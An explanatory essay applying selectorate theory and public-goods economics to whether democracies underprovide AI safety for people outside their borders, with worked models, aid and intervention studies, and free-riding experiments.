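# Whether democracies do too little for AI safety beyond their borders

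## Winning coalitions and goods that cross borders

AI safety is the work of preventing AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or a loss of human control. A few countries, chiefly the United States and China, build the most advanced systems, but a catastrophe caused by one of these systems could harm people in every country. Most of the world's population therefore depends for its safety on governments it has no part in choosing. Some of those governments are democracies, which have a reputation for looking after their own citizens, but one well-known theory of politics gives a reason to doubt that they do enough for everyone else.

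The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The theory assumes that leaders want to stay in office, if only because they can achieve nothing else in politics otherwise. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. In a modern democracy this is the electorate, and in an autocracy it may be the people with the right party or military rank. The winning coalition (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office.

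Even in a democracy, the winning coalition (W) can be much smaller than a majority. In a two-party parliamentary system with one seat per district, a prime minister needs half the legislators, and each of them needs about half the voters in one district, so about a quarter of the electorate is enough. That is still millions of people, whereas a military ruler may need only a few dozen officers, which is why a democracy counts as a large-coalition government and such a military regime as a small-coalition one.

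### How coalition size changes what a leader buys

Leaders can reward their supporters with private goods or public goods. Private goods, such as money, a post or a monopoly licence, benefit only the recipient. Public goods, such as national defence or the rule of law, are benefits that nobody can be excluded from and that one person can use without leaving less for others.

Suppose a leader has 100 million dollars to spend. She can divide it among her supporters or build flood defences worth 50 dollars to every citizen. If she needs 1,000 supporters, each can have 100,000 dollars, and none would swap that for the flood defences. If she needs 50 million, each gets only two dollars, and the flood defences are worth 25 times as much to them. At two million supporters, the two options are worth the same, because each cash share is also 50 dollars. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the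 Survival of Leaders* (2002), by the same four political scientists, uses a smaller version of this example, with a budget of 1,000 dollars and coalitions of 10 and 100. In both versions, the democratic leader doesn't have to be a better person to choose the public good, because private rewards split among so many supporters are too small to keep their loyalty.

Real leaders mix the two kinds of reward, and the formal model has a condition for the best mix:

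V_x / p = V_g / W

Here V_x is the extra satisfaction a supporter gets from one more unit of public goods, p is the price of that unit, and V_g is the extra satisfaction from one more unit of private goods. Since every supporter has to receive one, a unit of private goods costs the leader W. As W grows, the right-hand side shrinks because money spent on private goods adds less satisfaction, and the leader moves money into public goods until the two sides are equal again. Private goods never quite disappear, which is why democracies still have patronage and pork-barrel spending.

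The size of the selectorate, S, matters too. A supporter who helps a challenger into office may not keep a place in the new leader's coalition, and in the model the chance of keeping one is W/S. With 1,000 supporters and a selectorate of a million, that chance is one in a thousand. Those supporters would probably lose large private rewards by defecting, so they stay loyal for comparatively little, and the leader keeps what she does not need to spend. With 50 million supporters and a selectorate of 100 million, the chance is one in two and supporters have far less to lose. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that a larger coalition raises both the leader's total spending and the share that goes to public goods. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2006) disputes the statistical evidence for this conclusion.

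Foreigners do not appear in this model. Its population consists of a country's residents, and the leader chooses what to buy only to satisfy her coalition. Residents with no say in choosing her still benefit from the flood defences she built for her supporters. People abroad likewise benefit if something she buys for her supporters happens to protect them too. Chin (2021), in *What Are Global Public Goods?*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, similarly describes good government as valuing the welfare of all citizens within a country's borders, including those not yet born.

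People abroad can still matter to a leader under this model, because it leaves open what her supporters care about. If voters want their government to protect people in other countries, that protection counts as a benefit to the coalition, and a leader has the same reason to provide it as she has to provide flood defences. How much a democracy will do for foreigners therefore depends a good deal on what its voters want, and can't be predicted from the theory alone.

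### Kinds of good

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the supplier can exclude people. Private goods have both properties and public goods have neither. A club good is a benefit that a group shares and can keep from outsiders, like a film in a cinema. Other goods, such as fish stocks, are open to all but depleted by use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* adds that technology and law can change which category a good belongs to. For example, anyone with a receiver could once tune in to any radio broadcast, but digital technology has made it possible to lock listeners out.

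Public goods also differ in reach. Street lighting benefits a neighbourhood, national defence benefits a country, and a global public good benefits people in all countries. Chin gives the everyday example of the metric system, which anyone can use without leaving less of it for others.

Public goods are prone to free-riding, which means enjoying a shared good while leaving others to pay for it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150. If they split the bill, each ends up 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays and they get no station, even though together they value it at 200. This is an extreme case of underprovision, which means that supply stops when one more unit would still be worth more to all the people it benefits,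 taken together, than it would cost.

A government can tax Bob and Sally to build the station, but no one has that power over countries. Chin points out that global institutions, where they exist, often lack the legal authority to tax or enforce rules, and that they deal with governments rather than citizens. The selectorate mechanism and free-riding are therefore separate reasons to expect countries to provide too little of a global public good, and free-riding would apply even if every government were a democracy.

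### AI safety goods and who benefits from them

A safety good is anything that lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest treatment of safety goods as public goods. It distinguishes the core good, AI systems that are safe and controllable, from the tools that help to supply it. Nobody can be excluded from the benefits of the core good. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had proposed a coalition of democracies whose members would share advanced chips with each other and deny them to adversaries, which would make the chips a club good. In reply, the Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* (2026) makes the same point about the danger, arguing that a catastrophic loss of control would harm members and non-members alike.

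The tools are more mixed, and for several of them the owner decides who shares the benefit.

| Safety good | Who benefits | Can the supplier shut outsiders out? |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | Every developer who uses it, and everyone exposed to their systems | No, once it is public |
| Testing before release | People wherever the model could do damage | Not from the protection, but from the methods and results |
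| Safeguards built into a model | Its users, and anyone whom a misuser might target | Not the potential victims |
| Incident warnings | Whoever receives them | Yes, if governments warn only their allies |
| Specialist staff and computing power for safety work | Mainly the country or company that has them | Yes, and their use in one place leaves less for another |
| Slower development | Everyone, including rivals who do not slow down | No |

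The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is itself a public good. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and any government can read it, whether or not it helped. The report also describes how, in 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those safeguards also protect many people who will never use the models.

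Safety work often makes AI systems more capable, or requires highly capable systems, so a country that shares its safety tools may also help a rival's AI programme. Blomquist and colleagues expect some countries to keep such tools private for this reason, even where sharing them would make everyone safer.

Pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up, is a different kind of contribution from paying for research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* separates cases where people must contribute resources from cases where they must accept a constraint, such as limiting pollution, and pacing is a constraint. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, drew a similar distinction using the economist Scott Barrett's classification of global public goods. Solving the technical problem of making advanced AI safe is a "single best effort"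 good, like deflecting an asteroid, because one capable country can do it for everybody and may well find it worth doing alone. Holding back from a race is a "mutual restraint" good, like the non-use of nuclear weapons, and depends on every country capable of racing. A government could fund research generously and still refuse to slow down, so its record on one is weak evidence about the other.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

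The charge that democracies do too little for global safety can mean that they supply less of it than the world needs. It can also mean that their advantage over autocracies in supplying a good shrinks or disappears when the benefits go abroad.

A hypothetical example shows that the first claim can be true whether or not the second is. Suppose the world would be best off if a country supplied 100 units of some safety good, and that a democracy supplies 25 while an otherwise similar autocracy supplies 10. The first claim is true because the democracy supplies far less than the world needs. The democratic edge, the extra amount that a large-coalition government supplies compared with a small-coalition one, is 15 units. The second claim is true only if this edge is smaller than the edge for a comparable good that benefits only people at home. If the democracy supplies 40 units of the domestic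 good and the autocracy supplies 25, the edge is also 15 and the second claim is false. If they supply 60 and 20, the domestic edge is 40 and the second claim is true.

The second claim is about the home share, the fraction of a good's total benefit that goes to the citizens of the country paying for it. If the claim is right, the democratic edge should shrink as the home share falls. The spread of democracy would still improve global safety if only the first claim holds, but not by enough, and treaties or shared funding would have to supply the rest. If the edge disappears altogether, the spread of democracy would do nothing for the part of AI safety that protects people abroad.

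Evidence that countries undersupply global goods is often weak evidence that democracies' advantage over autocracies is smaller for those goods than for domestic ones. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) criticises "some countries" for putting their own security and interests above global common goods, but that criticism of undersupply would apply equally to a democracy or an autocracy. *National Institutions and Global Public Goods* (Bättig and Bernauer, 2009) compared forms of government across 185 countries from 1990 to 2004. It found that democracies made stronger political commitments on climate change, but it did not find the same positive effect on emissions. Democracies therefore keep some advantage in at least one global good, at the level of commitments. A study of climate policy alone cannot show whether that advantage is smaller than the one for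 schools or roads.

### Four positions

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a selectorate analysis of AI safety across borders. Blomquist and colleagues treat states as the actors and do not examine how their leaders stay in office. AI Impacts came closer in 2016, when it warned that leaders who controlled a superintelligent AI might capture its benefits for their own country or even just for their political allies, but it did not compare democracies with autocracies. The argument therefore has to draw on research into foreign aid, war and climate, which are imperfect comparisons. In aid and war, much of the harm can fall on foreigners alone, whereas climate damage also reaches the countries that cause it, as an AI catastrophe probably would.

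Critics argue that democratic leaders discount harm abroad because the victims cannot vote them out. Similarly, *A Political Economy of Aid* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2009) finds that aid deals benefit the leaders on both sides and hurt the recipient's citizens but not the donor's. Defenders of democracy answer that large-coalition governments still contribute more to global goods than small-coalition ones do, even if they contribute too little. Another answer is that self-interest is enough when the catastrophe would strike at home. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* argues along these lines that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much higher spending on prevention. Others argue that rivalry between states matters more than the form of government. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower six months behind the leading country keeps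 advancing at full speed and itself becomes a source of global catastrophe, however careful the leader is.

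## The case that democratic leaders discount harm abroad

Democratic leaders who neglect people abroad may still give foreign aid, because it can buy policies that their own voters want. In the model in *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2007), a donor government uses its voters' money to pay another government for such a policy, and the people of the recipient country can end up worse off than they would have been without aid.

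### Aid in exchange for policy

Both leaders in the model want to stay in office as long as possible. The donor's leader wants a concession from the other government, such as lower tariffs or a peace treaty with an ally. Such a concession benefits people throughout the donor country, as a public good does, so a leader with a large coalition has the same reason to buy it as to build flood defences.

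Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also expect donors to have selectorates that are small relative to their coalitions. Supporters of such a leader risk little by defecting, so she must keep delivering policies they like.

The recipient's leader can exchange a policy concession for aid only if his own people dislike the concession, since otherwise the donor wouldn't need to pay for it. Granting it loses him support, so he has to compensate his coalition. As Bueno de Mesquita and Smith point out in their 2009 paper, this is much easier for a leader who rewards a few supporters with private goods than for one who relies on public goods to reward millions.

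Suppose a concession is worth 2 dollars to each of the donor's 100 million citizens and costs each of the recipient's 20 million residents the equivalent of 30 dollars. An autocrat with 1,000 supporters can make up their losses for 30,000 dollars. If the donor offers 10 million, the autocrat can pay every supporter 3,000 dollars and have 7 million left. The donor's citizens pay 10 cents each for something worth 2 dollars. The other residents of the recipient country lose 30 dollars each and get nothing. The two populations together lose a net 400 million dollars, but neither leader has a reason to turn the deal down.

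A democratic leader in the same country, with a coalition of 10 million, would need 300 million dollars just to make up her supporters' losses. That is more than the concession is worth to the whole donor population, so there is no deal. If the policy cost her people only 15 dollars each, she would need 150 million, and the donor would still gain from the deal. She would then get far more aid than the autocrat. Because larger coalitions take more money to compensate, the model predicts that small-coalition governments are more likely to get aid, but that among the governments that get any, those with larger coalitions get more.

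In a paper quoted in thirdwave's *Foreign Aid* (2015), Bueno de Mesquita describes who gains and who loses when a government gives aid in exchange for a policy concession. The donor's voters get a policy they like, the donor's leader becomes slightly more likely to win their votes, and the recipient's leader gets money to keep his coalition loyal. The people of the recipient country lose twice, because their government gives up a policy they favoured and the money helps that government stay in power.

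Aid may also affect how the recipient government treats its opponents. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, considers a leader who fears a revolution. He can appease potential revolutionaries with more public goods, or suppress the public goods that help them organise, such as freedom of assembly. His choice depends partly on where the government's revenue comes from, and the paper argues that aid, like oil money, helps autocrats survive mass movements.

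Bueno de Mesquita and Smith say their model explains why many people in poor countries hate the United States and also want to live there. In their model, an American president depends on a large coalition, which gives her reason both to look after residents and to buy policies that harm people abroad.

### What the aid records show

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the model on American aid since the Second World War in their 2007 paper, and on aid from members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, between 1960 and 2001 in their 2009 paper. Both results supported the model. In the OECD data, the donors were wealthy governments with large coalitions, and relatively poor governments with small coalitions were the most likely to get aid. Among recipients, the amount of aid rose with the size of the leader's coalition, the country's wealth and the salience of the policy at stake.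 They concluded that OECD members had little humanitarian motivation.

Only some of these results help distinguish aid given as a purchase from aid given as charity. Donors who wanted to relieve poverty would also give to poor countries with small-coalition governments, because many of the world's poorest people live there. They might also give more to governments with larger coalitions, hoping that more accountable governments will spend the money well. The link with wealth is harder to explain as charity, because a donor guided by need would give more to the poorer of two otherwise similar recipients, and OECD members tended to do the opposite.

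Individual cases fit the model too. In the passage that thirdwave reproduces, Bueno de Mesquita notes that Egypt, which made peace with Israel, gets a lot of aid, while most African countries have less valuable concessions to offer and get relatively little. He adds that even the Scandinavian countries give disproportionately to small-coalition dictatorships and seem to get trade concessions in return.

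The pattern may have weakened after the Cold War. *Evidence on Changes in Aid Allocation Criteria* (Claessens, Cassimon and Van Campenhout, 2009) examines how 22 donors divided their aid among 147 countries from 1970 to 2004. After the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, donors paid more attention to a country's poverty and the quality of its policies and institutions, most clearly in the late 1990s. Most of the big donors were democracies both before and after 1989, so a change in coalition size is unlikely to explain the shift. Perhaps some concessions lost their value when the Soviet Union stopped competing for them, which would fit the model. Donors may also have had humanitarian aims all along and become freer to act on them.

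Some harm abroad also affects the donor country. *Aid Allocation and Targeted Development in an Increasingly Connected World* (2017) argues that rich countries are less and less able to insulate themselves from the effects of underdevelopment elsewhere, and that they direct aid to the places where they expect those effects to be large. A collapsing economy can send migrants abroad and cost foreign exporters their customers, and an ally that suffers from a democracy's policies can withdraw its cooperation. A leader can take this into account without caring about foreigners at all. The discount on harm abroad should therefore be much smaller for people in neighbouring, allied or commercially important countries than for people elsewhere.

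Leaders also act from conviction. Greene and Licht (2023), in *Donor Political Preferences and the Allocation of Aid*, point out that the heads of Western governments lead parties with long-term priorities and often have to manage coalition partners. These leaders use aid partly to carry out their party's ideology, or give a coalition partner control of aid policy as part of a bargain. Selectorate theory can explain this if the party's voters share its concern for foreigners, which surveys can test. A leader who regularly gave up votes to help people abroad would be an exception to the theory.

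A policy bought with aid need not harm anyone. Tan also uses selectorate theory in *International Aid and Democracy Promotion* and observes that donors and recipients share an interest in economic development, whereas authoritarian recipients have strong reasons to resist democratisation. Kazuto Ohtsuki extends the idea to public goods that cross borders. In his model, aid can draw the more democratic recipients into costly joint efforts to produce such goods, because democratic institutions reduce their leaders' temptation to divert the money to pork-barrel spending. Donors instead use aid to less democratic governments to buy concessions that serve only the donors.

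Aid tied to AI policy could reduce harm abroad or increase it. A democracy could pay other governments to report AI incidents or accept inspections, and Ohtsuki's model suggests that other democracies would be more reliable partners. It could also pay for permission to build and test risky systems in a country whose residents object, and an autocrat would probably sell that permission for less. The democracy's choice would depend on what its own voters wanted.

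### Why an elected leader may prefer an autocrat abroad

Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2006), in *Intervention and Democracy*, apply similar reasoning to military force. An elected leader who sends troops abroad needs a result that her voters value, usually a change in the other country's policy. Suppose she removes a hostile government and can influence what replaces it. A new democracy would answer to its own voters, who may want the opposite of what hers want and can vote out a friendly government. An autocrat may suit her better, because he can keep an unpopular promise as long as he can pay a small group of supporters.

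Autocratic interveners also prefer autocracies, but for a different reason. *Superpower Interventions and Their Consequences for Democracy* (Easterly, Satyanath and Berger, 2008) summarises the argument that autocratic interveners want resources for their own insiders, which non-democratic governments can hand over more easily.

A Hoover Institution article on this research uses the American invasion of Iraq as an example. The White House had told voters that Iraq was the key to winning the war on terror, so they expected the next Iraqi government to be an ally. Free elections could not guarantee that. The article lists more reliable methods, such as propping up a sympathetic autocrat, or appointing a friendly interim government and letting it hold elections when conditions permit. An intervener can also design an electoral system that its preferred side is almost certain to win. Voters back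 home, glad the war is over, are generally willing to believe that the new government is on its way to democracy.

Bueno de Mesquita and Downs tested three hypotheses about interventions by democracies, autocracies and the United Nations. They compared how democracy developed in each target country with an estimate of how it would have developed without intervention. The results strongly supported all three hypotheses. Interventions generally brought little or no improvement in democracy, and often eroded it somewhat.

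According to the Hoover article, the United States intervened more than 35 times in developing countries between the Second World War and the early 2000s. Only Colombia, where the United States decided in 1989 to join the fight against drugs, became a full and stable democracy within ten years. In Guatemala, where the United States intervened several times, the law and the legislature constrained the executive substantially less in 1982 than in 1972. Interventions by Britain, France and Canada were no more successful.

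A success rate below 3% is less damning than it sounds, because full democracy within ten years is a high bar and the count includes flyovers and advisory missions, which nobody would expect to transform a country. Neighbouring countries generally made more progress towards democracy over the same decade. That is more telling, but still an imperfect comparison, because governments tend to intervene in countries that are already in trouble. Earlier studies had more mixed results. Some of those that Easterly and colleagues review found that interventions by democracies encouraged democratic reform in the short term and caused instability later.

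### American and Soviet interventions compared

Easterly and colleagues tried to separate the effect of an intervention from the problems that prompted it, and they compared a democracy's interventions with an autocracy's. They used their own archival research and histories that draw on declassified documents to identify American and Soviet efforts, most of them covert, to install or prop up leaders during the Cold War. The CIA helped install leaders in 24 of the 127 countries studied, and the KGB or its predecessor did so in 16.

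The researchers divided the Cold War into five-year periods and measured how an intervention in one period affected democracy in the next, allowing for how democratic the country already was, its income, its growth and its region. A country counted as democratic only if power had changed hands after an election, which excluded regimes that rigged their elections.

The superpowers may have intervened in countries where democracy was about to fail anyway, so Easterly and colleagues used geography to predict where they would intervene. The United States was less likely to intervene close to Moscow, where it could expect stiff resistance. The Soviet Union was less likely to intervene in the Americas and most of Western Europe, which had fallen within the American security perimeter by May 1945. If, after accounting for income and growth, geography affected later democracy only by changing the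 likelihood of intervention, then the predicted interventions work somewhat like a natural experiment.

Using this method, Easterly and colleagues found that American interventions reduced democracy in the following five years by 36% and Soviet ones by 33%. An intervention by either superpower meant roughly 1.2 more years of authoritarian rule in those five. When they used another statistical method and looked separately at the moment when a superpower installed a leader, the falls were 18% for the United States and 23% for the Soviet Union. Democracy tended to recover after a superpower stopped controlling who led the country.

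The two effects may be less alike than these figures suggest. The Soviet estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 2.4 extra years of authoritarian rule. On Polity, a different measure of democracy that relies on subjective ratings, the American effect was statistically significant in some versions of the analysis but not in others. Easterly and colleagues distrust Polity here because its ratings come from the Western side of the Cold War. The data are consistent with American interventions having been somewhat less or somewhat more harmful than Soviet ones. American interventions were also more common, occurring in 26% of the country periods in the main dataset, compared with 11% for Soviet ones.

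This study comes closer than the research on aid to testing whether the democratic edge disappears abroad. The two superpowers treated their own citizens very differently, yet their interventions seem to have done similar damage to the political rights of people abroad. However, the study compares only one democracy with one autocracy, in a single rivalry. Easterly and colleagues think each superpower wanted to repress the other's sympathisers, and that a local leader free of checks and balances could do this more easily. That explanation relies on rivalry rather than winning coalitions, and the result fits either account.

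### Protection for members only

American voters did not live under the governments that the CIA installed, just as a donor's citizens do not live under the policies their government buys with aid. AI fits this pattern only if a democratic leader can protect her own citizens from a danger while leaving people elsewhere exposed to it. *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision* (Arena and Nicoletti 2014) gives a reason to think she would do this if she could.

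Arena and Nicoletti built relatively simple models from selectorate theory's core assumptions and found that two of its best-known predictions depend on a few modelling choices that those assumptions do not justify. Without these choices, the theory does not clearly predict that democracies will stay at peace with one another or that leaders with larger coalitions will rely on public goods, though such leaders may be more likely to provide club goods. Arena and Nicoletti still think that the size of the winning coalition matters, and they propose a revised version of the theory centred on it.

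The flood defences from the earlier example show why a leader might prefer a club good. A leader who needs 50 million supporters builds the defences for 100 million dollars if her only alternative is to give supporters cash. Suppose she could instead protect only the regions where her supporters live, for 60 million. They would be equally safe, and she would have 40 million left for other rewards. She would protect everyone only if leaving people out were impossible or too expensive.

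Democratic leaders often find it difficult to exclude some of their own citizens from benefits. Voting is secret and supporters live next door to opponents, so the group that benefits may have to include most citizens. Foreigners are much easier to exclude because they live across a border and carry different passports. Arena and Nicoletti write about how leaders reward people at home, but their argument seems to apply more strongly to people abroad.

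The theory's originators still link coalition size to public goods. *Political Life Cycles*, by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, finds that leaders provide fewer public goods the longer they have been in power, but that the size of their coalition matters more. Such findings don't show how leaders treat foreigners, because in a study of national policy, a benefit that reaches every citizen but stops at the border can look just like a public good.

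In AI, a national club good would be protection or access that a government reserves for its citizens and allies. The government might use AI to defend its own hospitals and power grid against cyberattacks, or stockpile vaccines for its own population in case someone uses AI to design a pathogen. Restricted access to the most capable AI models can also be a club good if domestic and allied organisations can use them first to repair their software.

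Suppose a country of 300 million people can spend a billion dollars on one of two projects. Safeguards built into AI models would save each of the world's 8 billion people 8 dollars in expected losses from misuse. Domestic defences would save each citizen 10 dollars and do nothing for anyone else. The safeguards are worth 64 billion dollars to the world and the defences only 3 billion. A leader whose voters care only about themselves still chooses the defences, because they save each voter 2 dollars more. An autocrat with 1,000 supporters would rather give them a million dollars each. In this example, the democracy does far more than the autocracy for its own citizens but no more for anyone else.

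It would not take much altruism to change the democratic leader's mind. She would choose the safeguards if protecting the rest of the world were worth more than 2 dollars to each voter. A larger gap between the two projects would require more altruism. If the domestic defences were worth 100 dollars to each citizen, each voter would have to value the safety of foreigners at more than 92 dollars.

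Cyber defences and vaccines can partly shield one population from AI misuse, but a government could not keep a catastrophic loss of control over AI outside its borders. Even with defences against misuse, an epidemic that starts in an unprotected country can spread to a protected one. A democratic leader therefore has the least reason to protect people who live outside her country's alliances and face dangers that she can keep away from her own voters.

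## How free-riding limits what a large coalition pays for

Even when a danger would reach every country, a leader will probably pay too little for protection because she counts only what it is worth to her supporters and because another country may already have paid for it. A simple model gives an idea of how large the shortfall could be.

### One leader and one global good

A leader has a budget R. She spends g on a global public good, such as published safety research, and divides the rest equally among her W supporters. Each supporter's payoff is

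(R − g)/W + v·ln G

Here G is all countries' total spending on the good, and v is how much each person values it. The logarithm, ln G, makes each extra dollar worth less than the one before. If v is 1 dollar, a 1% increase in total spending is worth about one cent to each person, however large the total.

An extra dollar spent on the global good costs each of the leader's W supporters 1/W dollars and is worth v/G to each of them. The leader keeps spending until this cost equals the benefit, which happens at G = vW. For the world's N people together, the extra dollar costs one dollar and is worth vN/G, so the best total is G = vN.

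Suppose v is 1 dollar and the world has 8 billion people. A democracy has 300 million people, and its leader needs the support of 150 million of them. An autocrat elsewhere needs 1.5 million supporters.

| Whose benefit counts | Number of people | Preferred total spending |
|---|---|---|
| The autocrat's supporters | 1.5 million | 1.5 million dollars |
| The democratic leader's supporters | 150 million | 150 million dollars |
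| All citizens of the democracy | 300 million | 300 million dollars |
| Everyone in the world | 8 billion | 8 billion dollars |

The democracy pays 150 million dollars and the autocrat pays nothing, because with that much already spent, another dollar would be worth only about one cent to all his supporters combined. The democracy provides 100 times what the autocrat would have provided alone, but only half of what would be best for its own citizens and less than 2% of what would be best for the world. Changing v, which is arbitrary here, would change the dollar amounts but not the ratios.

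The border explains much more of this shortfall than the size of the coalition does. A leader who needed every citizen's support would double her spending to 300 million dollars, which is still under 4% of the total that would be best for the world.

### When a second democracy joins

Suppose there is also a smaller democracy whose leader needs 40 million supporters. She would spend 40 million dollars if nobody else paid, but the total is already 150 million, so she pays nothing and the total stays at 150 million.

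If the two democratic leaders decided together and counted the benefits to all 190 million of their supporters, they would spend $190 million. The extra $40 million would be worth about $35.5 million to the larger coalition and $9.5 million to the smaller one. Both coalitions would gain only if the larger democracy paid between $30.5 million and $35.5 million of the extra amount. It would then pay at least 95% of the total, although its coalition is less than four times as big as the smaller one. Its voters might well object to that split, even though it would leave them better off than no deal.

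The model clearly implies that democracies provide too little of a global good, but its implications for their edge over the autocrat are mixed. If the good benefited only people at home and was worth the same to each of them, the larger democracy would spend 150 million dollars, the smaller one 40 million and the autocrat 1.5 million. When the benefits also go abroad, the larger democracy still spends 150 million, while the smaller one and the autocrat spend nothing. The larger democracy's edge therefore does not shrink, but the smaller one's disappears.

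Taken literally, the model implies that a single country pays for each global good. If everyone valued the good equally, that country would be India, which has by far the largest electorate of any democracy. If people in richer countries were willing to pay more for safety, it might be the United States. In reality, several countries usually contribute to a global good, so some of the model's assumptions must be too strong.

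### What depends on the assumptions

One of these assumptions is that the payoff is linear in money, meaning that a dollar is worth the same to a supporter however many she already has. The budget R therefore does not appear in G = vW, and a government with money to spare spends no more than one that can only just afford its preferred total.

Suppose instead that an extra dollar is worth less to people who have more money, so that the first part of the payoff becomes ln((R − g)/W). The leader then prefers G = v(R − g), whatever the size of her coalition. If the autocrat and the democratic leader had equal amounts to hand out, each of the autocrat's supporters would get 100 times as much as each of the democratic leader's. They would also each lose 100 times as much when an extra dollar went to the global good, but they would miss each dollar only a hundredth as much, so the two effects cancel.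 In this model, democracies have an edge only if the value of an extra dollar falls more slowly than that as people get richer.

This version also spreads the cost across countries. Suppose two governments each have 1,000 million dollars and v = 1. Either would spend 500 million alone. When both contribute, each spends about 333 million, so the total rises to 667 million instead of staying at 500 million. The good is still undersupplied, since a joint decision would give 1,000 million if their coalitions were the same size.

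The model also assumes that a dollar does as much good whichever country spends it. This is a fair approximation for published research, since developers anywhere can use it. It fits the testing of AI models less well, because tests in one country do not make up for a lack of tests in another. The assumption does not hold for goods that need a minimum total contribution, or some effort from every country.

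*The Politics of Global Public Goods* (Harstad, 2024) starts from different assumptions. It assumes that each country's benefit rises in proportion to total contributions, and that each extra unit a country contributes costs it more than the last. Each country then contributes the same amount whatever the others do, but the total is still too low. In the simplest case, with ten identical countries, each contributes a tenth of what would be best for all of them.

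Free-riding also limits how many countries will join a treaty in this model. Suppose each unit any country contributes is worth 1 to every country, and a country's cost is half the square of its own contribution. A country acting alone contributes one unit, and each member of a four-country treaty contributes four. Counting only what these four countries contribute, a member gets 16 in benefits at a cost of 8, a net gain of 8. If it leaves, it contributes one unit and the remaining three contribute three each, so it gets 10 in benefits at a cost of 0.5, a net gain of 9.5. The fourth member therefore does better by leaving, and no treaty with more than three members is stable. Harstad notes that many real agreements are much larger, which has led economists to look for features of treaties and domestic politics that could explain this.

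### Electing a tougher negotiator

Voters can undermine an agreement meant to reduce free-riding between governments through their choice of who negotiates it. Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2005), in *International environmental agreements and strategic voting*, show why voters may support a candidate who cares less about the environment than they do. Economists call this strategic delegation. A leader who sees little benefit in cutting pollution will agree only to small cuts, so her country pays less while still benefiting from other countries' cuts.

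Suppose that, in Harstad's model, five countries each get a benefit of 10 from every unit any of them contributes, and each again pays half the square of its own contribution. Acting alone, each contributes 10 units and has a net benefit of 450. If their leaders share their voters' preferences and agree on what is best for all five, each country contributes 50 units and has a net benefit of 1,250.

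Voters in one of these countries can gain even more by electing a leader who dislikes contributing so much that she sees each unit as costing 40 more than it does. In the negotiations she agrees to only 10 units while the others still contribute 50 each, and her country's net benefit rises to 2,050. Voters in the other four countries have the same incentive. If all five countries elect such leaders, each contributes 10 units and its net benefit falls back to 450, the same as without an agreement.

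Buchholz and colleagues reach a similar result for pollution that affects all countries equally. Voters elect politicians who ignore the environment, and the agreement those politicians reach achieves nothing. Voters can be better off if governments cannot negotiate at all, because voters then have less reason to elect someone who doesn't share their concern, and the environment may suffer less damage.

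These results depend on the details of the models. Harstad notes that strategic delegation exactly cancels the gains from cooperation only because of the particular equations he uses. In Spycher and Winkler's model of climate agreements, the outcome depends on the order of events. If a country joins an agreement first and chooses its representative afterwards, strategic delegation defeats attempts to attract more members with less ambitious terms. If it chooses the representative first and she then decides whether to join, the outcome can be the best possible one for voters.

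Strategic delegation is also hard for voters. They have to foresee how a candidate would affect an international negotiation and care enough about the result to let it outweigh taxes, healthcare and everything else at stake in a national election. Party leaders and legislators are more likely to think this way when they choose a negotiator. The tactic isn't limited to democracies, since an autocrat can also send a stubborn envoy.

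### Elected delegates in the laboratory

*Providing global public goods* (Kocher, Tan and Yu, 2014) reports an experiment on elections and free-riding with 126 students in Munich. The students played in societies of nine, divided into three groups of three, like countries with three citizens each. Every player received 20 points in each of 18 rounds and could keep them or contribute them to a common fund. The experimenters increased the fund by half and divided it equally among all nine players.

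Each point contributed therefore returned half a point to the contributor's own group and one point to the other two groups. Every contribution left the society better off but the contributing group worse off, as when a country pays for a global good.

In six of the societies, each player decided how much to contribute. In the other eight, each group elected a delegate every three rounds, who set the contributions of all three members, including her own. A purely selfish delegate would contribute nothing and make the other two contribute everything, so contributions would average 66.7% of the players' points.

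Players contributed an average of 9.6% without delegates and 48.3% with them. Few delegates took advantage of their own group, and 85% of the time they set the same contribution for all three members. But average contributions with delegates fell from about 60% in the first round to about 35% in the last. Three of the eight societies with delegates averaged between 25% and 36%, and only one did better than the 66.7% that selfish delegates would have produced.

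The election results help explain the decline. In the first election, 19 of the 24 groups chose the member who had contributed most in an earlier part of the experiment. In later elections, sitting delegates had a strong advantage, but it was smaller the further their group's contributions had been above the society's average. Delegates also tended to cut contributions after a round in which their group had given more than the others. Kocher and colleagues conclude that voters did not want their own delegate or the other groups to exploit them, and that contributions fell as delegates tried to avoid giving more than other delegates.

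In the first election, most groups chose a generous delegate, contrary to the prediction of strategic delegation. However, the delegates did not negotiate with one another, so a tougher delegate could not have won a better deal. Voters turned against generosity only after they had seen other groups give less. In the model with two democracies, a deal benefits both coalitions only if the larger democracy pays at least 95% of the total. A leader who accepted such a deal could lose the next election once voters saw how little the other democracy gave.

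Hamman, Weber and Woon, in *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, found much better results when a single delegate decided for everyone. Groups generally elected public-spirited leaders, replaced those who did not require full contributions, and fully provided the public good, although in some groups a bare majority exploited the rest. Elections therefore seem to work well when the voters are also the beneficiaries. The decline in the Munich experiment began when three electorates shared the benefits and each could remove only its own delegate.

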